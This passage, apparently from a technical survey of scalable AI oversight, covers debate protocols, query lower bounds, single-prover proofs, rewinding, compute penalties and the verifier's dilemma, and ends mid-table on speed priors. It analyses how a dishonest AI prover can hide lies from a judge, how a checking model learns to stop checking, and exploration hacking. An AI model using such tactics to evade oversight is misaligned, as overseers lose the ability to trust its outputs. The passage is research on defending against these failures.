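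In the first case, all of Alice's answers are correct. The checker asks at most m questions, so the probabilities that it asks about each endpoint of the tree add up to at most m. If every split in the tree has fractional block sensitivity at least ρ, then the probabilities for some sensitive block of endpoints add up to at most m/ρ<sup>d</sup>.

In a second world, people would give the opposite answers at exactly those endpoints. This reverses the truth value of the main claim, but Alice plays as if nothing had changed. The checker can detect the difference only by asking about one of those endpoints, which happens with probability at most m/ρ<sup>d</sup>. So to reach the right verdict in both worlds with an error of at most ε, it must ask at least (1 − 2ε) · ρ<sup>d</sup> questions.

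In the three-level tree where Alice counts 66 of 99 papers in support at every split, ρ<sup>d</sup> is about 58.5. If a checker asks ten questions, its chance of accepting can differ by at most 17 percentage points between the two worlds. To be right 99% of the time in both, it must ask at least 58 questions. The protocol used 293, about five times as many.

The exponent d appears because the liar can hide her lie at every level. At the top, she chooses a set of sub-claims that would overturn the verdict and that receives at most 1/ρ of the checker's attention. She chooses again inside each of these, and the fractions multiply. Li and colleagues note that the ρ<sup>d</sup> scale follows from earlier work by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013), *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, on how fractional block sensitivity behaves when one rule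 feeds into another. Ordinary block sensitivity would have given wrong answers. For example, Gilmer and colleagues discuss a six-input rule whose block sensitivity is 4 but grows by a factor of about 4.5 per level when copies of the rule feed into one another.

The bound is called instance-wise because it applies to each argument, with that argument's own ρ. A worst-case bound would show only that some arguments take a lot of computation to check.

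The lower bound is consistent with some earlier results that may seem to contradict it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumed all-powerful debaters when they showed that a judge can read only 23 bits of a million-gate circuit, so their result doesn't count the computation Bob needs to find the bad gate. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge asks at most one question, but Bob runs all T steps himself, including those that call for human judgment. This agrees with the bound, since ρ<sup>d</sup> for a transcript is T.

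Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved a related barrier for single-prover systems in 2025. Chen and colleagues give the intuition that if a result depends on every one of many answers from a random oracle, a verifier has to check them all. An honest opponent can do that checking instead, but under Li and colleagues' accounting the honest side still does the work.

### What might get around the bound

The theorem requires every endpoint of the tree to be a different question. If all the endpoints of a large AND are the same question, a single human judgment settles the whole tree. Real arguments often contain some repetition. For example, many papers may rely on the same survey, and one ruling on the survey could settle a group of sub-claims.

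The lower bound also requires that the second world in the proof be possible. In the RSA-2048 example, ten intervals per level and 309 levels give ρ<sup>d</sup> = 10<sup>309</sup>, yet Bob knows almost at once that Alice is wrong. The bound doesn't apply to him because arithmetic fixes the answers at the endpoints, and his primality test rules out the world in which no factor exists. Human judgments also follow patterns. Someone who rejects a method in one study will probably reject it in the next, so a protocol that used such patterns might need fewer questions, though it would be only as reliable as the patterns.

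A more drastic option, from classical complexity theory, is to stop treating human judgment as a black box. The proof that a single untrusted prover can convince a quick verifier of any true PSPACE statement rewrites the computation as a polynomial and evaluates it at points that correspond to no ordinary input. Doing this for human judgment would require something like its source code, because people asked whether a study is 17/5 sound can't be expected to give answers that fit a polynomial. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that these methods will carry over, but leave open whether a milder relaxation would help. They also suggest that a protocol might exploit Alice's limits, since Bob can solve the same problems she can and the lower bound lets her use any strategy, but they do not have such a protocol.

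*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) instead changes the oracle so that each answer comes with a digital signature, which anyone can check without asking the question again. In the lower bound's second world, Alice could no longer behave as if nothing had changed, because she could not forge signatures on the answers she needs. With signed answers and standard cryptographic assumptions, one prover can convince a quick verifier without an honest opponent or a sturdy argument, but the verifier has to trust whoever holds the signing key.

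Signatures suit databases and laboratory instruments, which can easily provide a million answers. When the oracle is a person, that person has to make and sign every judgment the computation uses. If a proof had a million steps that each needed human judgment, it would be quick to verify, but people would first have to make a million judgments.

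## Proofs by a single prover without an opponent

Every protocol described so far relies on an honest Bob. If both copies of a model favor the same false answer, nobody objects and the judge accepts it. Chen and colleagues' July 2026 paper therefore has Alice prove her claim to the judge without an opponent. Her honest overhead can then be compared only with the work of solving the problem directly.

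### What a lone prover cannot do

In an interactive proof, an untrusted prover convinces a quick judge by answering questions. Rewriting the computation as a polynomial makes this possible because two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points. A lie about one step becomes a lie at nearly every point, and the judge can expose it by checking one point at random. Human judgment has no polynomial form, so a lie about one judgment affects only that judgment.

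Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that this obstacle is unavoidable for computations in general. For some programs of t steps that consult an oracle with random answers, the number of questions the judge asks the oracle must grow at least as fast as t in every proof system. This holds even if Alice and the judge exchange many messages, and even if the proof only has to withstand cheaters with limited computation.

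Suppose a program asks a million unrelated yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yes answers is odd. Alice can reverse the result by lying about a single answer, and a judge who checks 10,000 of the questions at random has a 1% chance of checking that one. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob would point out the lie to the judge. Without Bob, a quick proof is possible only for some computations or some oracles.

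### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues restrict the computation, which they write as a circuit with some gates that query the oracle. They call the circuit ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If an ε-robust circuit makes a million queries and ε is 10%, a liar has to falsify more than 100,000 answers to change the output. A false answer may also change later queries, so the definition counts a later answer as wrong only if it differs from the oracle's answer to the new query.

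In the simplest case, no question depends on the answer to another, and the proof has three parts:

1. Alice evaluates the circuit and lists every question with its answer. She and the judge run an interactive proof that the list leads to the claimed output. It ends with the judge choosing a number of entries proportional to 1/ε.
2. Alice reveals those entries, and the judge puts each question to the oracle and compares the answers.
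3. Alice proves that the circuit really asks those questions, so that she cannot substitute easier ones.

The first proof guarantees only that a list far from every acceptable list will probably fail. This is enough for an ε-robust circuit, because the true list is far from any list that supports a false output. It would be too weak for an ordinary circuit, where one false entry could change the output.

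When questions depend on earlier answers, Alice could adjust her earlier entries to fit whatever the judge asks about later ones. Chen and colleagues prevent this by having her send checksums of the whole list at the start. The judge then works backward through the levels of questions, with one proof for each level.

For a circuit with ℓ oracle questions and depth D, the judge's computation grows with εℓD + 1/ε, so lowering ε reduces the judge's other steps but increases the number of questions it asks the oracle. With a million questions in the circuit, a depth of 100 and ε = 10%, the judge asks around ten questions and performs around ten million other steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. A circuit that tolerates 10% wrong answers also tolerates 0.1%, so the judge could instead ask around 1,000 questions and perform around 100,000 other steps. If the oracle is a person, asking ten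 questions is better, because trusted software can perform the ten million steps in a fraction of a second.

### What Alice pays

The theorem bounds the honest prover's time only by some polynomial in S and σ, where S is the number of gates and the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 2<sup>−σ</sup>. Chen and colleagues do not give the polynomial's degree. For a circuit of a million gates, degree one would mean a million operations, degree two a trillion, and degree three 10<sup>18</sup>. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest player's time is O(T log T), or about 20 million operations for a program of a million steps. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether giving up the opponent makes honest play take less computation or far more.

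A second version uses cryptography to reduce the judge's work. Alice sends a short fingerprint of her list, and she cannot later switch to a different list without breaking a cryptographic hash function. The judge asks to see 2/ε random entries, or 20 when ε is 10%. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the chance that every checked entry is correct is at most 1/e², or about 14%. Alice's time is now poly(S, λ)/ε, where λ sets the strength of the cryptography. The polynomial's exponent is again unspecified.

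### Robustness as a form of low sensitivity

Robustness is closely related to the fractional block sensitivity that determines ρ in the protocol of Li and colleagues. They show that an ε-robust computation has sensitivity of at most order 1/ε. To see why, give each of the ℓ oracle answers a weight of 1/(εℓ). Any set of answers that can change the output has more than εℓ members, so its weights add up to more than 1. These weights therefore satisfy the constraints of Bob's linear program. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that satisfies those constraints, so it is at most ℓ × 1/(εℓ) = 1/ε.

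This figure covers the whole computation, so it should be compared with ρ<sup>d</sup> rather than with ρ for one split. In the three-level tree where Alice counts 66 of 99 papers in support at every split, overturning the verdict takes 17 changes at each level, or 17³ = 4,913 of the 970,299 endpoints. The tree therefore tolerates errors in about 0.5% of its endpoints, and 1/ε is about 198, while ρ³ is about 59. 1/ε is larger because equal weights waste checks on papers that Alice does not count in support. A judge who picks endpoints uniformly needs about 910 checks to catch a liar 99% of the time, while one who samples by sensitivity needs 293.

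### Oracles with algebraic structure

Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that handles fragile computations but restricts the oracle instead. The oracle must be a low-degree polynomial that anyone can evaluate at any point of a large finite number system. Alice commits to a polynomial G that encodes her questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers, then proves that these answers lead to the claimed output. The judge picks a random point u, asks Alice for G(u) and F(u), and checks with a single oracle query that F(u) is the oracle's answer to G(u).

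Human judgment does not meet this requirement, but a database can. A standard method turns a database of a billion entries into a polynomial in 30 variables of degree about 30. If the computation looks up a million entries and F is false anywhere, F can match the oracle at no more than about 30 million points, so a judge choosing from 2<sup>128</sup> points will almost certainly notice the error.

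Honest Alice may need up to 30 million oracle queries to construct F, compared with a million to run the computation. The theorem counts each query as one step, which understates the work on both sides. The polynomial's value at a random point depends on all billion entries, so whoever answers the judge's single question has to process the whole database. The judge also has to trust that party.

### Rewinding the prover

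In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use the judge's control over the machine Alice runs on, an advantage that cryptographers usually lack. The judge can save a snapshot of her state, ask a question, restore the snapshot and ask another, so Alice answers the second question without remembering the first. Cross-examination in debate relies on the same ability to question an earlier copy of a player.

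Rewinding replaces the cryptographic fingerprint. Alice evaluates the circuit and records the value of every gate, including the oracle's answers. She then applies an error-correcting code, which turns the record into a longer string and makes the strings for any two different records differ in many places. She keeps this string to herself. To read each symbol, the judge restores Alice to the moment she finished the string and asks for that symbol. Her answer cannot depend on the judge's other questions, so it is as if she had published the string in advance.

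The judge first checks a few symbols to verify that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. The judge then picks (ln 6)/ε random oracle gates, rounded up, and asks the oracle their questions. When ε is 10%, this is 18 questions. If the output is false, more than 10% of the recorded answers are wrong, so the chance that all 18 are right is below one in six. Including errors in the other checks, a dishonest prover succeeds at most one time in three, and repeating the proof makes the chance of success as small as the judge wants.

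Honest Alice's time is now proportional to S, plus a term of order 1/ε, instead of an unspecified polynomial. After a preprocessing step that reads the circuit once, the judge's time depends only on 1/ε and the lengths of the input and output, apart from logarithms. The guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computation. Guan and colleagues consider this valuable because AI is increasing scrutiny of unproven cryptographic assumptions.

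The analysis additionally assumes that Alice has no storage outside the snapshot. If she can leave a note in a file that the judge does not restore, she can find out what the judge has already asked and adapt her answers. The analysis also ignores the time needed to save and restore, although each restore of a real model requires copying its state.

### What the proof costs in practice

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on a task modeled on the digit experiment in the 2018 debate paper. Their oracle was an image classifier that took six random pixels of a picture and predicted whether they came from a given digit. The circuit queried it on many random sets of pixels and took a majority vote. They used 50 pictures and between 256 and 67 million queries per picture. Whatever the number of queries, the circuit typically tolerated wrong answers to 30–32% of them.

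The judge typically asked 74 to 80 questions at every size and had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false claim. At the largest size, the circuit contained 840,000 times as many questions as the judge asked. The judge ran in 12% of the time needed to evaluate the circuit directly, and Alice took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation.

A factor of 60 probably overstates the prover's overhead for realistic oracles. The classifier's answers had been computed in advance, so each question took a fraction of a nanosecond to look up, and the whole proof took 0.9 seconds. If each answer instead took a model one millisecond, the 67 million questions would take almost 19 hours, and the proof would still add only about a second. The judge would also start to save at much smaller sizes.

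In a second experiment, with no oracle, Guan and colleagues replaced the cryptography in the proof inside Flock, a recent cryptographic system, with rewinding. The prover ran about twice as fast. Part of the gain came from a lower security requirement, because a cheater can repeatedly try to forge a cryptographic proof in private but gets only one attempt under rewinding, which the judge observes.

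Both experiments used ordinary programs as provers. A language model in Alice's place might predict human answers imperfectly, and the judge rejects the proof after a single mismatch. If 1% of its answers are wrong, it passes 18 checks about 83% of the time but 76 checks about 47% of the time. The judge could instead count mismatches and reject only if there are too many. In the digit experiment, a liar would have had to give about 30% wrong answers, or more than 20 mismatches in 76 checks, which is easy to distinguish from an honest error rate of 1%.

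### Comparison with competing provers

Õ bounds in the table omit constant and logarithmic factors. Here k is the number of levels of dependent questions, n is the length of the input, and m is the length of the output. The bounds for the last three protocols hold for a fixed chance of error.

| Protocol | Assumption | Honest players' time | Judge's work | Honest opponent needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
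| Doubly-efficient debate, full transcript | Program of T steps, fixed in advance | O(T log T) each | At most 1 oracle query; O(l log T) time | Yes |
| Sampling by sensitivity | Every split has sensitivity at most ρ | Alice: O(d(T<sub>D</sub> + qT)) per run; Bob: d linear programs per run | About ρ<sup>d</sup> log n oracle queries | Only to measure sensitivity and sample |
| Robust circuit, no cryptography | ε-robust on every input | poly(S, σ) | Õ(σk/ε) oracle queries; Õ(σk(εℓD + 1/ε + n)) time | No |
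| Robust circuit, with cryptography | ε-robust on every input; cheater's computation limited | poly(S, λ)/ε | O(1/ε) oracle queries; Õ(1/ε + n) time | No |
| Low-degree oracle | Oracle is a low-degree polynomial; cheater's computation limited | poly(S, λ) | 1 oracle query; Õ(n) time | No |
| Rewinding | ε-robust on the given input; no storage outside the snapshot | O(n + m + S) + Õ(1/ε) | O(1/ε) oracle queries; Õ(n + m + 1/ε) time after preprocessing | No |

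In sampling by sensitivity, Bob solves a linear program and draws a random number. Trusted software could do both when the splits are small, so this protocol hardly needs a second AI either. Its advantage is that Alice can write her argument as she goes, whereas the single-prover protocols need the whole circuit at the start. Li and colleagues call the two frameworks incomparable for this reason.

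### Where the cost of refutation goes

An opponent is unnecessary in a robust computation because refuting a lie already takes little computation. If lying requires more than 10% of the answers to be false, anyone who checks answers at random finds a false one after about ten tries on average. This checking takes no special skill, so the judge can do it without Bob. An obfuscated argument can't come from a robust computation because it has too few false statements.

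For fragile computations, such as the program that counts a million answers, removing Bob shifts the work of refutation from an AI to the people who answer the judge's questions.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes, but a liar can concentrate false answers on one question. Suppose a conclusion depends on all of 1,000 judgments, and 99 people make each one. Alice can overturn the conclusion by falsifying 50 of the 99,000 answers, all to the same question. The computation therefore tolerates only 49 wrong answers, or about 0.05%, so the judge needs around 3,600 spot checks for one run of the rewinding protocol. Asking one person each of the original questions would have taken 1,000 judgments. Adding more people per question would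 not help, because the number of answers Alice has to falsify grows only in proportion to the total.

Redundancy helps only if many different judgments support the conclusion, so that no small group of them decides it. Barbara and colleagues' theorem implies that no general method can give every computation this property when the oracle's answers are unrelated. Chen and colleagues leave open which real oversight tasks have this property.

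Someone must also know that the computation is robust before trusting the proof. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice loses if her argument is too sensitive. The single-prover protocols have no such check, so if the true vote is close, a dishonest prover can change the result with a few false answers that the judge will probably miss. Guan and colleagues require robustness only for the input at hand, which is easier to satisfy than Chen and colleagues' requirement that it hold for every input. But their experiment measured robustness by counting all the votes, which is the work the proof is supposed to avoid.

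For a simple vote, the judge can avoid this problem by requiring Alice to prove a two-thirds majority instead of a bare one. If most of the true answers are no, she then has to falsify at least a sixth of the answers, however close the vote was. But an honest Alice with a 55% majority could not prove her claim, much as she would lose under a strict limit on ρ.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a judge who wants only a majority vote can estimate it without a prover by sampling about as many answers. A proof is useful when the circuit processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and their experiment included neither. The judge also needs a description of the computation, so these protocols, like doubly-efficient debate, do not cover tasks that people cannot specify step by step.

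## Training when compute has a price

The guarantees in the previous sections are about whether the honest player wins, however much of the permitted computation that takes. But a developer may also train the players to use less computation. The reward might include a compute penalty, such as a small deduction for every token a model generates, or selection might favor programs that run fast. If honest play needs more computation than lying, it can then win debates and still receive less reward.

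### Games in which thinking costs something

In ordinary game theory, the computation players use to choose their moves doesn't affect their payoffs. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) have each player choose a program, and payoffs depend on the programs' complexity as well as the players' moves. Complexity can mean running time, memory, program length or use of random bits.

In the opening example, a player sees a large odd number and must decide whether it is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer. But a right answer earns only $1 more than declining, so the player should decline once the number is large enough that the computation costs more than $1.

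A charge for computation can also leave a game with no equilibrium. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with equal probability. Suppose players lose 1 point for using a program that always plays the same move and 2 points for using one that randomizes. A player who randomizes could then switch to a single best reply, which does at least as well on average and saves a point. But fixed moves are not stable either, since each loses to another. Halpern and Pass prove that equilibria exist under some natural conditions, such as when randomizing adds no charge.

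Charges can also make players worse off for disclosing everything they know. In another of their examples, two players each hold a long string of bits. The strings are either identical or differ in all but at most k places, and the players earn a point for finding out which, provided each sends fewer than k + 2 bits to a mediator. Sending the first k + 1 bits is an equilibrium, but sending the whole string never is. In standard theory, by contrast, a game with a mediator can always be redesigned so that players truthfully report everything they know.

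Charging for computation sometimes improves behavior. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length, players who aren't charged should betray each other from the start. If they are charged for memory and the game is long enough, they can sustain cooperation, because a profitable betrayal requires a program with more memory. Halpern and Pass also note that any strategies a computer can carry out become dominant if the charges for all other strategies are high enough. A developer can't use this to enforce honesty directly, because they would have to recognize the dishonest strategies to charge for them.

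Their model assumes that players already know how much computation each program uses and can find the best one without any computation. In debate, training has to search for the best program, and that search takes computation.

### The verifier's dilemma

In blockchains, the shared ledgers behind currencies such as Bitcoin, the computers that check transactions have a reason to skip the check. These computers, called miners, race to add the next block of transactions, and the winner earns a reward. Miners are supposed to verify a block before building on it, but nobody pays them for this, and it takes time away from the race. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) used the term "verifier's dilemma" for the choice between verifying a block and accepting it unchecked.

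In July 2015, Bitcoin's ledger split twice because miners had built on invalid blocks without properly checking them, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks*. Wilcox (2015), in *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue*, warned Bitcoin's developers that any cost of verifying transactions gives miners a reason not to verify them, offset only by the risk of building on a bad block.

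In *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*, Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020) estimated how much a miner gains by skipping verification. They measured the running times of about 324,000 transactions on Ethereum, another blockchain, and used them in a simulation. With blocks of the size then in use, a miner who never verified earned less than 2% extra. With blocks 16 times as large, verification took about 3 seconds out of every 12, and a miner with a tenth of the network's computing power earned about 22% extra by skipping it. These figures assume that everyone else verifies and all blocks are valid.

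The problem extends beyond mining. In *It Takes Two*, Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) consider any system in which a verifier reports success or failure, an honest proof always passes, and checking costs something. They prove that no payment scheme has an equilibrium in which the prover and the verifier are both honest all the time. If the prover never cheats, an honest verifier always reports success, so a lazy verifier can report success without checking, collect the same payment and save the cost.

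Debate has the same structure. If Alice is always honest, she wins whatever Bob does, so he gains nothing by checking her and should stop. Once he stops, she should lie whenever lying takes less computation.

### A worked example

This example game uses invented figures. A win is worth +1 and a loss −1. Lying saves Alice s = 0.1 in computation. Bob can check her argument once, which lowers his payoff by κ = 0.05 and catches a lie with probability p. If he doesn't check, or his check finds nothing, Alice wins.

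Catching a lie turns Bob's loss into a win, which is worth 2 to him and costs Alice 2. On average, therefore:

- Bob's gain from checking = 2p × (chance that Alice lies) − κ
- Alice's gain from lying = s − 2p × (chance that Bob checks)

Bob would always check if his gain were positive and never check if it were negative. In an equilibrium where both players vary their behavior, both gains must be zero. Alice then lies with probability κ/(2p), and Bob checks with probability s/(2p). With p = 1/4, she lies in 10% of debates and he checks in 20%.

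| Chance that a check catches a lie (p) | Alice lies | Bob checks | Share of all debates won by a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 10% | 20% | 9.5% |
| 1/8 | 20% | 40% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 40% | 80% | 38% |
| 1/32 | always | always | 97% |
| 1/64 | always | never | 100% |

How often Alice lies depends on Bob's costs, not on hers. If the developer halves her cost of honest play, Bob checks half as often and she still lies in 10% of debates when p is 1/4. To reduce lying, the developer has to make checking cheaper or more effective.

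Bob will check only if κ is below 2p, because a check is worth 2p when he is certain that Alice is lying. With p = 1/64, a check is worth 0.031 and costs 0.05, so he never checks and she always lies. With p = 1/32, a check is worth 0.0625, so Bob always checks, but Alice still lies because lying saves her 0.1 and her expected loss from it is only 0.0625.

Repeating the check does not relax the condition. Each new check subtracts another κ from Bob's payoff and has the same chance of finding the lie, so if the first isn't worth running, neither is the next. At p = 1/64, the 293 checks needed to catch a lie 99% of the time would subtract 14.65 from Bob's payoff for a gain of at most 2. Where the condition does hold, a second check is usually worth less than the first, because finding no lie the first time makes it less likely that Alice lied. Repetition helps a little at p = 1/32, where the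 threat of a second check makes Alice lie about 80% of the time instead of always.

### What this means for the protocols

In doubly-efficient debate, p is 1 because Bob always finds the false step if he runs the whole program, but κ is the cost of that entire run. If a million steps cost 0.05, Alice lies in 2.5% of debates about million-step programs. At 40 million steps, the run costs as much as catching a lie is worth to Bob, so he has no reason to check.

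When Bob samples sub-claims by sensitivity, p can be as low as ρ<sup>−d</sup>, the bound that Li and colleagues proved. With ρ = 4, one level of splitting gives the 1/4 in the table and three levels give the 1/64. Trusted software could do Bob's part, leaving him no opportunity to be lazy, so the problem is Alice's incentive to be honest. At three levels she expects to lose only 0.031 by lying, so she will be honest only if honesty costs her less than that. An honest Alice has to answer every sub-claim in each split, so even a modest price per token could push her cost above this amount.

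Prover–estimator debate leaves an even smaller margin. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/256 of the final stake. If she instead guesses the answer, is right half the time and challenges none of Bob's probabilities, she earns about half as much against an honest Bob. Working out the truth therefore earns her about 0.002 more than guessing, and a larger compute penalty would train her to guess.

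The equilibrium theorem in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper is stricter still. It requires each player's reward to be within ε/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> of the best available, which is about 0.00004 in the same example if ε is 1%. If a compute penalty leads a player to give up more unpenalized reward than this, the theorem no longer applies, even if training optimizes the penalized reward perfectly.

Who commits first also changes the outcome. If Alice commits first in the checking game, as she does in prover–estimator debate, and p is 1/4, she does best by lying in just under 10% of debates. Checking would then lower Bob's expected reward, so he never checks and her lies go uncaught. If Bob commits first to checking slightly more than 20% of the time, Alice does best by never lying. His checks then reduce his reward by about 0.01 per debate and find no lies, so training on his own reward would teach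 him to stop checking.

### Caps, prices and rare rewards

A compute budget can make honest play fail in different ways, which need different remedies. One is a hard cap, which can make the honest strategy impossible to carry out. If a true claim needs a transcript of a million steps and the developer limits Alice to half a million, she can't finish the argument and loses, however large the reward for winning. Only a higher cap or a shorter argument would help.

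When compute has a price, the honest strategy is still available, but the players don't choose it. Doubling the payoffs for winning and losing has the same effect as halving the price of compute, so it would halve the rate of lying in the table's first row.

Training can also fail when compute is free and the cap is generous, because the reward for honesty comes too rarely. Under the original recursive rules, if Bob has to guess, he catches a single flaw once in q<sup>d</sup> debates, where q is the number of sub-claims per split and d is the number of levels. With ten sub-claims and six levels, that is once in a million debates. If each training update uses 10,000 debates, about 99% of updates contain no catch, and so no evidence that challenging Alice is worthwhile.

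A compute penalty makes this worse, because Bob loses points in every debate he checks. Suppose the penalty is one millionth of a point. When Alice always lies, a check earns Bob twice that on average before the penalty, so checking still raises his average score. But almost every update reflects only the penalty, and training may discourage checking long before Bob first catches a lie.

Running more debates does not always make up for rare rewards. Lechner and colleagues proved that opposed debaters can fail to learn in settings where cooperating debaters succeed.

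If Bob misses lies, a developer can find out why. If Bob improves when the developer raises the cap, the cap was too low. If he improves when the developer removes the price on his checks, the price was too high. If neither change helps but training on many more debates does, the rewards were too rare.

### Making checks worthwhile

The simplest remedy is to leave Bob's checking out of the compute penalty. With κ = 0, an honest equilibrium exists again in the worked example, provided 2p is larger than s. But this equilibrium is fragile because Bob earns the same reward against an always-honest Alice whether he checks or not, so his reward does nothing to maintain his skill at checking. The developer still has to pay for the computation, and may need to cap it to stop Bob from wasting it.

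Faster checks also reduce the gain from skipping them. In Alharby and colleagues' model, when a miner runs four processors in parallel, that gain falls from about 22% to 12%, even if 40% of the transactions have to run one after another.

A developer might pay Bob to check, as long as he really does it. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, reject this approach for their system, TrueBit, because paying a verifier to check doesn't guarantee that the verifier looked carefully. Their setting is close to debate with priced computation. A solver performs a computation for a fee, and a verifier may dispute the result. The two then narrow the disagreement to a single step, which the blockchain's miners judge.

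#### Paying for catches

One can instead give Bob a bonus only when he exposes a lie and the judge confirms it. With p = 1/4, a bonus of 8 on top of the usual 2 lowers Alice's lying rate from 10% to 2%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take a total reward of 200. No finite reward brings it to zero, because Bob's expected reward from catches approaches zero as lies become rare. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about any bounded reward.

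A bonus for Bob also does not deter Alice when her expected loss from lying is too small. With p = 1/64, she saves 0.1 by lying and loses 2 one time in 64, even if Bob checks every debate. To deter her, the developer would have to make her lose more than 6.4 when she is caught.

Large bonuses encourage false accusations, so *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) pairs rewards for finding errors with penalties for false alarms. Li and colleagues cite large-scale training for mathematics that already checks the critic, with one model criticizing a proof and another criticizing the criticism. Experiments by Zouak and colleagues also support confirming each reported error. A small model trained only on successful counterexamples lost its ability to recognize true theorems, but rewarding it for computer-checked counterexamples largely prevented this.

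When no judge can confirm that a reported flaw is real, Zhao and colleagues propose rewarding several verifiers according to how their reports compare. Their guarantee assumes that the verifiers' mistakes are independent given the true answer. Two copies of one language model would probably overlook the same flaws, and the scheme would then reward them for agreeing.

#### Planting errors

To ensure that verifiers have errors to find, Teutsch and Reitwießner's TrueBit occasionally forces a solver to submit a wrong answer and pays a jackpot to a verifier who catches it. In the worked example with p = 1/4, Bob will check every debate if slightly more than 10% contain planted lies. If Alice then tells a lie of her own, she saves only 0.1 and expects to lose 0.5, so she stays honest. This gets around Zhao and colleagues' theorem because some proofs are now false even when the prover is honest.

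Alharby and colleagues simulated planted errors on Ethereum. When 4% of blocks were deliberately invalid, the gain from skipping verification fell from about 22% to 13.6% with the large blocks. With the smaller blocks then in use, a miner who skipped verification lost about 5%. Planting errors therefore reversed the incentive to skip verification where checking took little time, but only weakened it where checking took longer. It also made extra work for honest miners, who had to verify and reject the invalid blocks.

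TrueBit's design has far fewer planted errors, about one in every thousand tasks, so its prizes must be much larger. At that rate, Bob would need a jackpot of 200 to cover his costs when p is 1/4, and of 3,200 when p is 1/64. He would win the larger jackpot only about once in 64,000 debates, so his rewards would again be too rare to learn from easily. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that users would have to pay between 5 and 50 times the cost of a computation to have it verified. Their figures come from a design, not from measurements of a running system.

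Planted errors would be harder to use in debate than in TrueBit. TrueBit's solver works out the right answer first and can then easily produce a wrong one, but a debate developer often does not know the right answer. Even with known answers, whoever plants a flaw knows where it is, unlike the flaw in an obfuscated argument, which nobody can locate. Bob might learn to find planted flaws and ignore the others. If the developer rewarded Alice for planting errors, as TrueBit pays its solver for forced errors, she would be practicing deception, so a separate model should write them.

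### What the safety case sketch assumes

UK AISI's 2025 sketch of a safety case treats these issues as part of the larger question of whether training reaches the equilibrium that the theorems describe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch considers a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The first of its four main claims is that debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do much better with any other policy.

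The sketch divides this claim into three parts. First, efficient players that achieve such an equilibrium must exist, which a proof would establish. Second, training must have settled down, which the developer would judge from diminishing returns and whether the outputs look reasonable. Third, it must have settled at a global equilibrium, not just a local one. The evidence for this third part is thin. Fast algorithms can solve Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table, but debate between language models is too large for that. UK AISI acknowledges that training might face "bad constants or exponents", because turning learned intuitions into step-by-step arguments could require enormous trees.

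The argument also depends on the models trying all the strategies that would earn them high rewards. A model might avoid a strategy so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. UK AISI lists several possible ways to rule this out but says nobody yet knows how to do so reliably.

This argument accounts for compute use only in part. Requiring efficient players addresses hard caps on compute only loosely. The concern about constants and exponents covers slow training, including training with rare rewards. But the players' rewards depend on who wins the debate, with no deduction for compute. If a developer adds a deduction, they are training toward the equilibrium of a different game, and a proof that the original game favors honesty no longer applies.

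A mixture of honesty and lies might still be acceptable, because the sketch allows a small error rate ε in settings where a few mistakes could not cause serious harm. In the worked example, keeping lies to a share ε of debates requires κ, the penalty for a check, to be at most 2pε. When p is 1/4, limiting lies to 1% of debates requires lowering κ from 0.05 to 0.005.

Penalizing Bob for the compute he uses to check claims matters more under the plan to continue training during deployment. Every answer and action would remain subject to debate, and if the earlier training succeeded, almost all of them would be honest. With lies so rare, Bob would have the least reason to spend compute looking for them.

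One of UK AISI's proposed tests for exploration hacking could also detect this problem. The developer keeps Alice fixed, trains Bob further and sees whether her reward falls. If the test removes the compute penalty on Bob's checks and Alice's reward drops sharply, the penalty may have kept him from running checks that would have caught her lies.

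## Speed priors and the cost of deception inside a network

Penalizing compute use affects how often a player gains by lying, and it may also affect what sort of player training produces. An AI that secretly plots against its developers has to use some computation to do so, so training that favors fast programs might eliminate such AIs. But saying something false is sometimes the quickest way to satisfy a judge, and in those cases favoring speed discourages honesty.

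### Short programs and fast programs

Many programs can produce the same data, so anyone predicting what comes next needs a way to choose among them. A prior does this by giving every program a weight before any data arrive. In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, and running time makes no difference. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2002 speed prior also takes running time into account. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter, 2016) describes a speed prior as essentially a probability distribution that gives little weight to strings that no program can compute efficiently.

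In a simple version, a program that is l bits long and runs for t steps has the weight

2<sup>−l</sup> ÷ t

Doubling the running time therefore lowers the weight as much as adding one bit. Suppose two programs produce the same data:

| Program | Length | Steps | Weight by length alone | Weight with running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and slow | 100 bits | 2<sup>40</sup> (about a trillion) | 2<sup>−100</sup> | 2<sup>−140</sup> |
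| Long and fast | 120 bits | 2<sup>10</sup> (about a thousand) | 2<sup>−120</sup> | 2<sup>−130</sup> |

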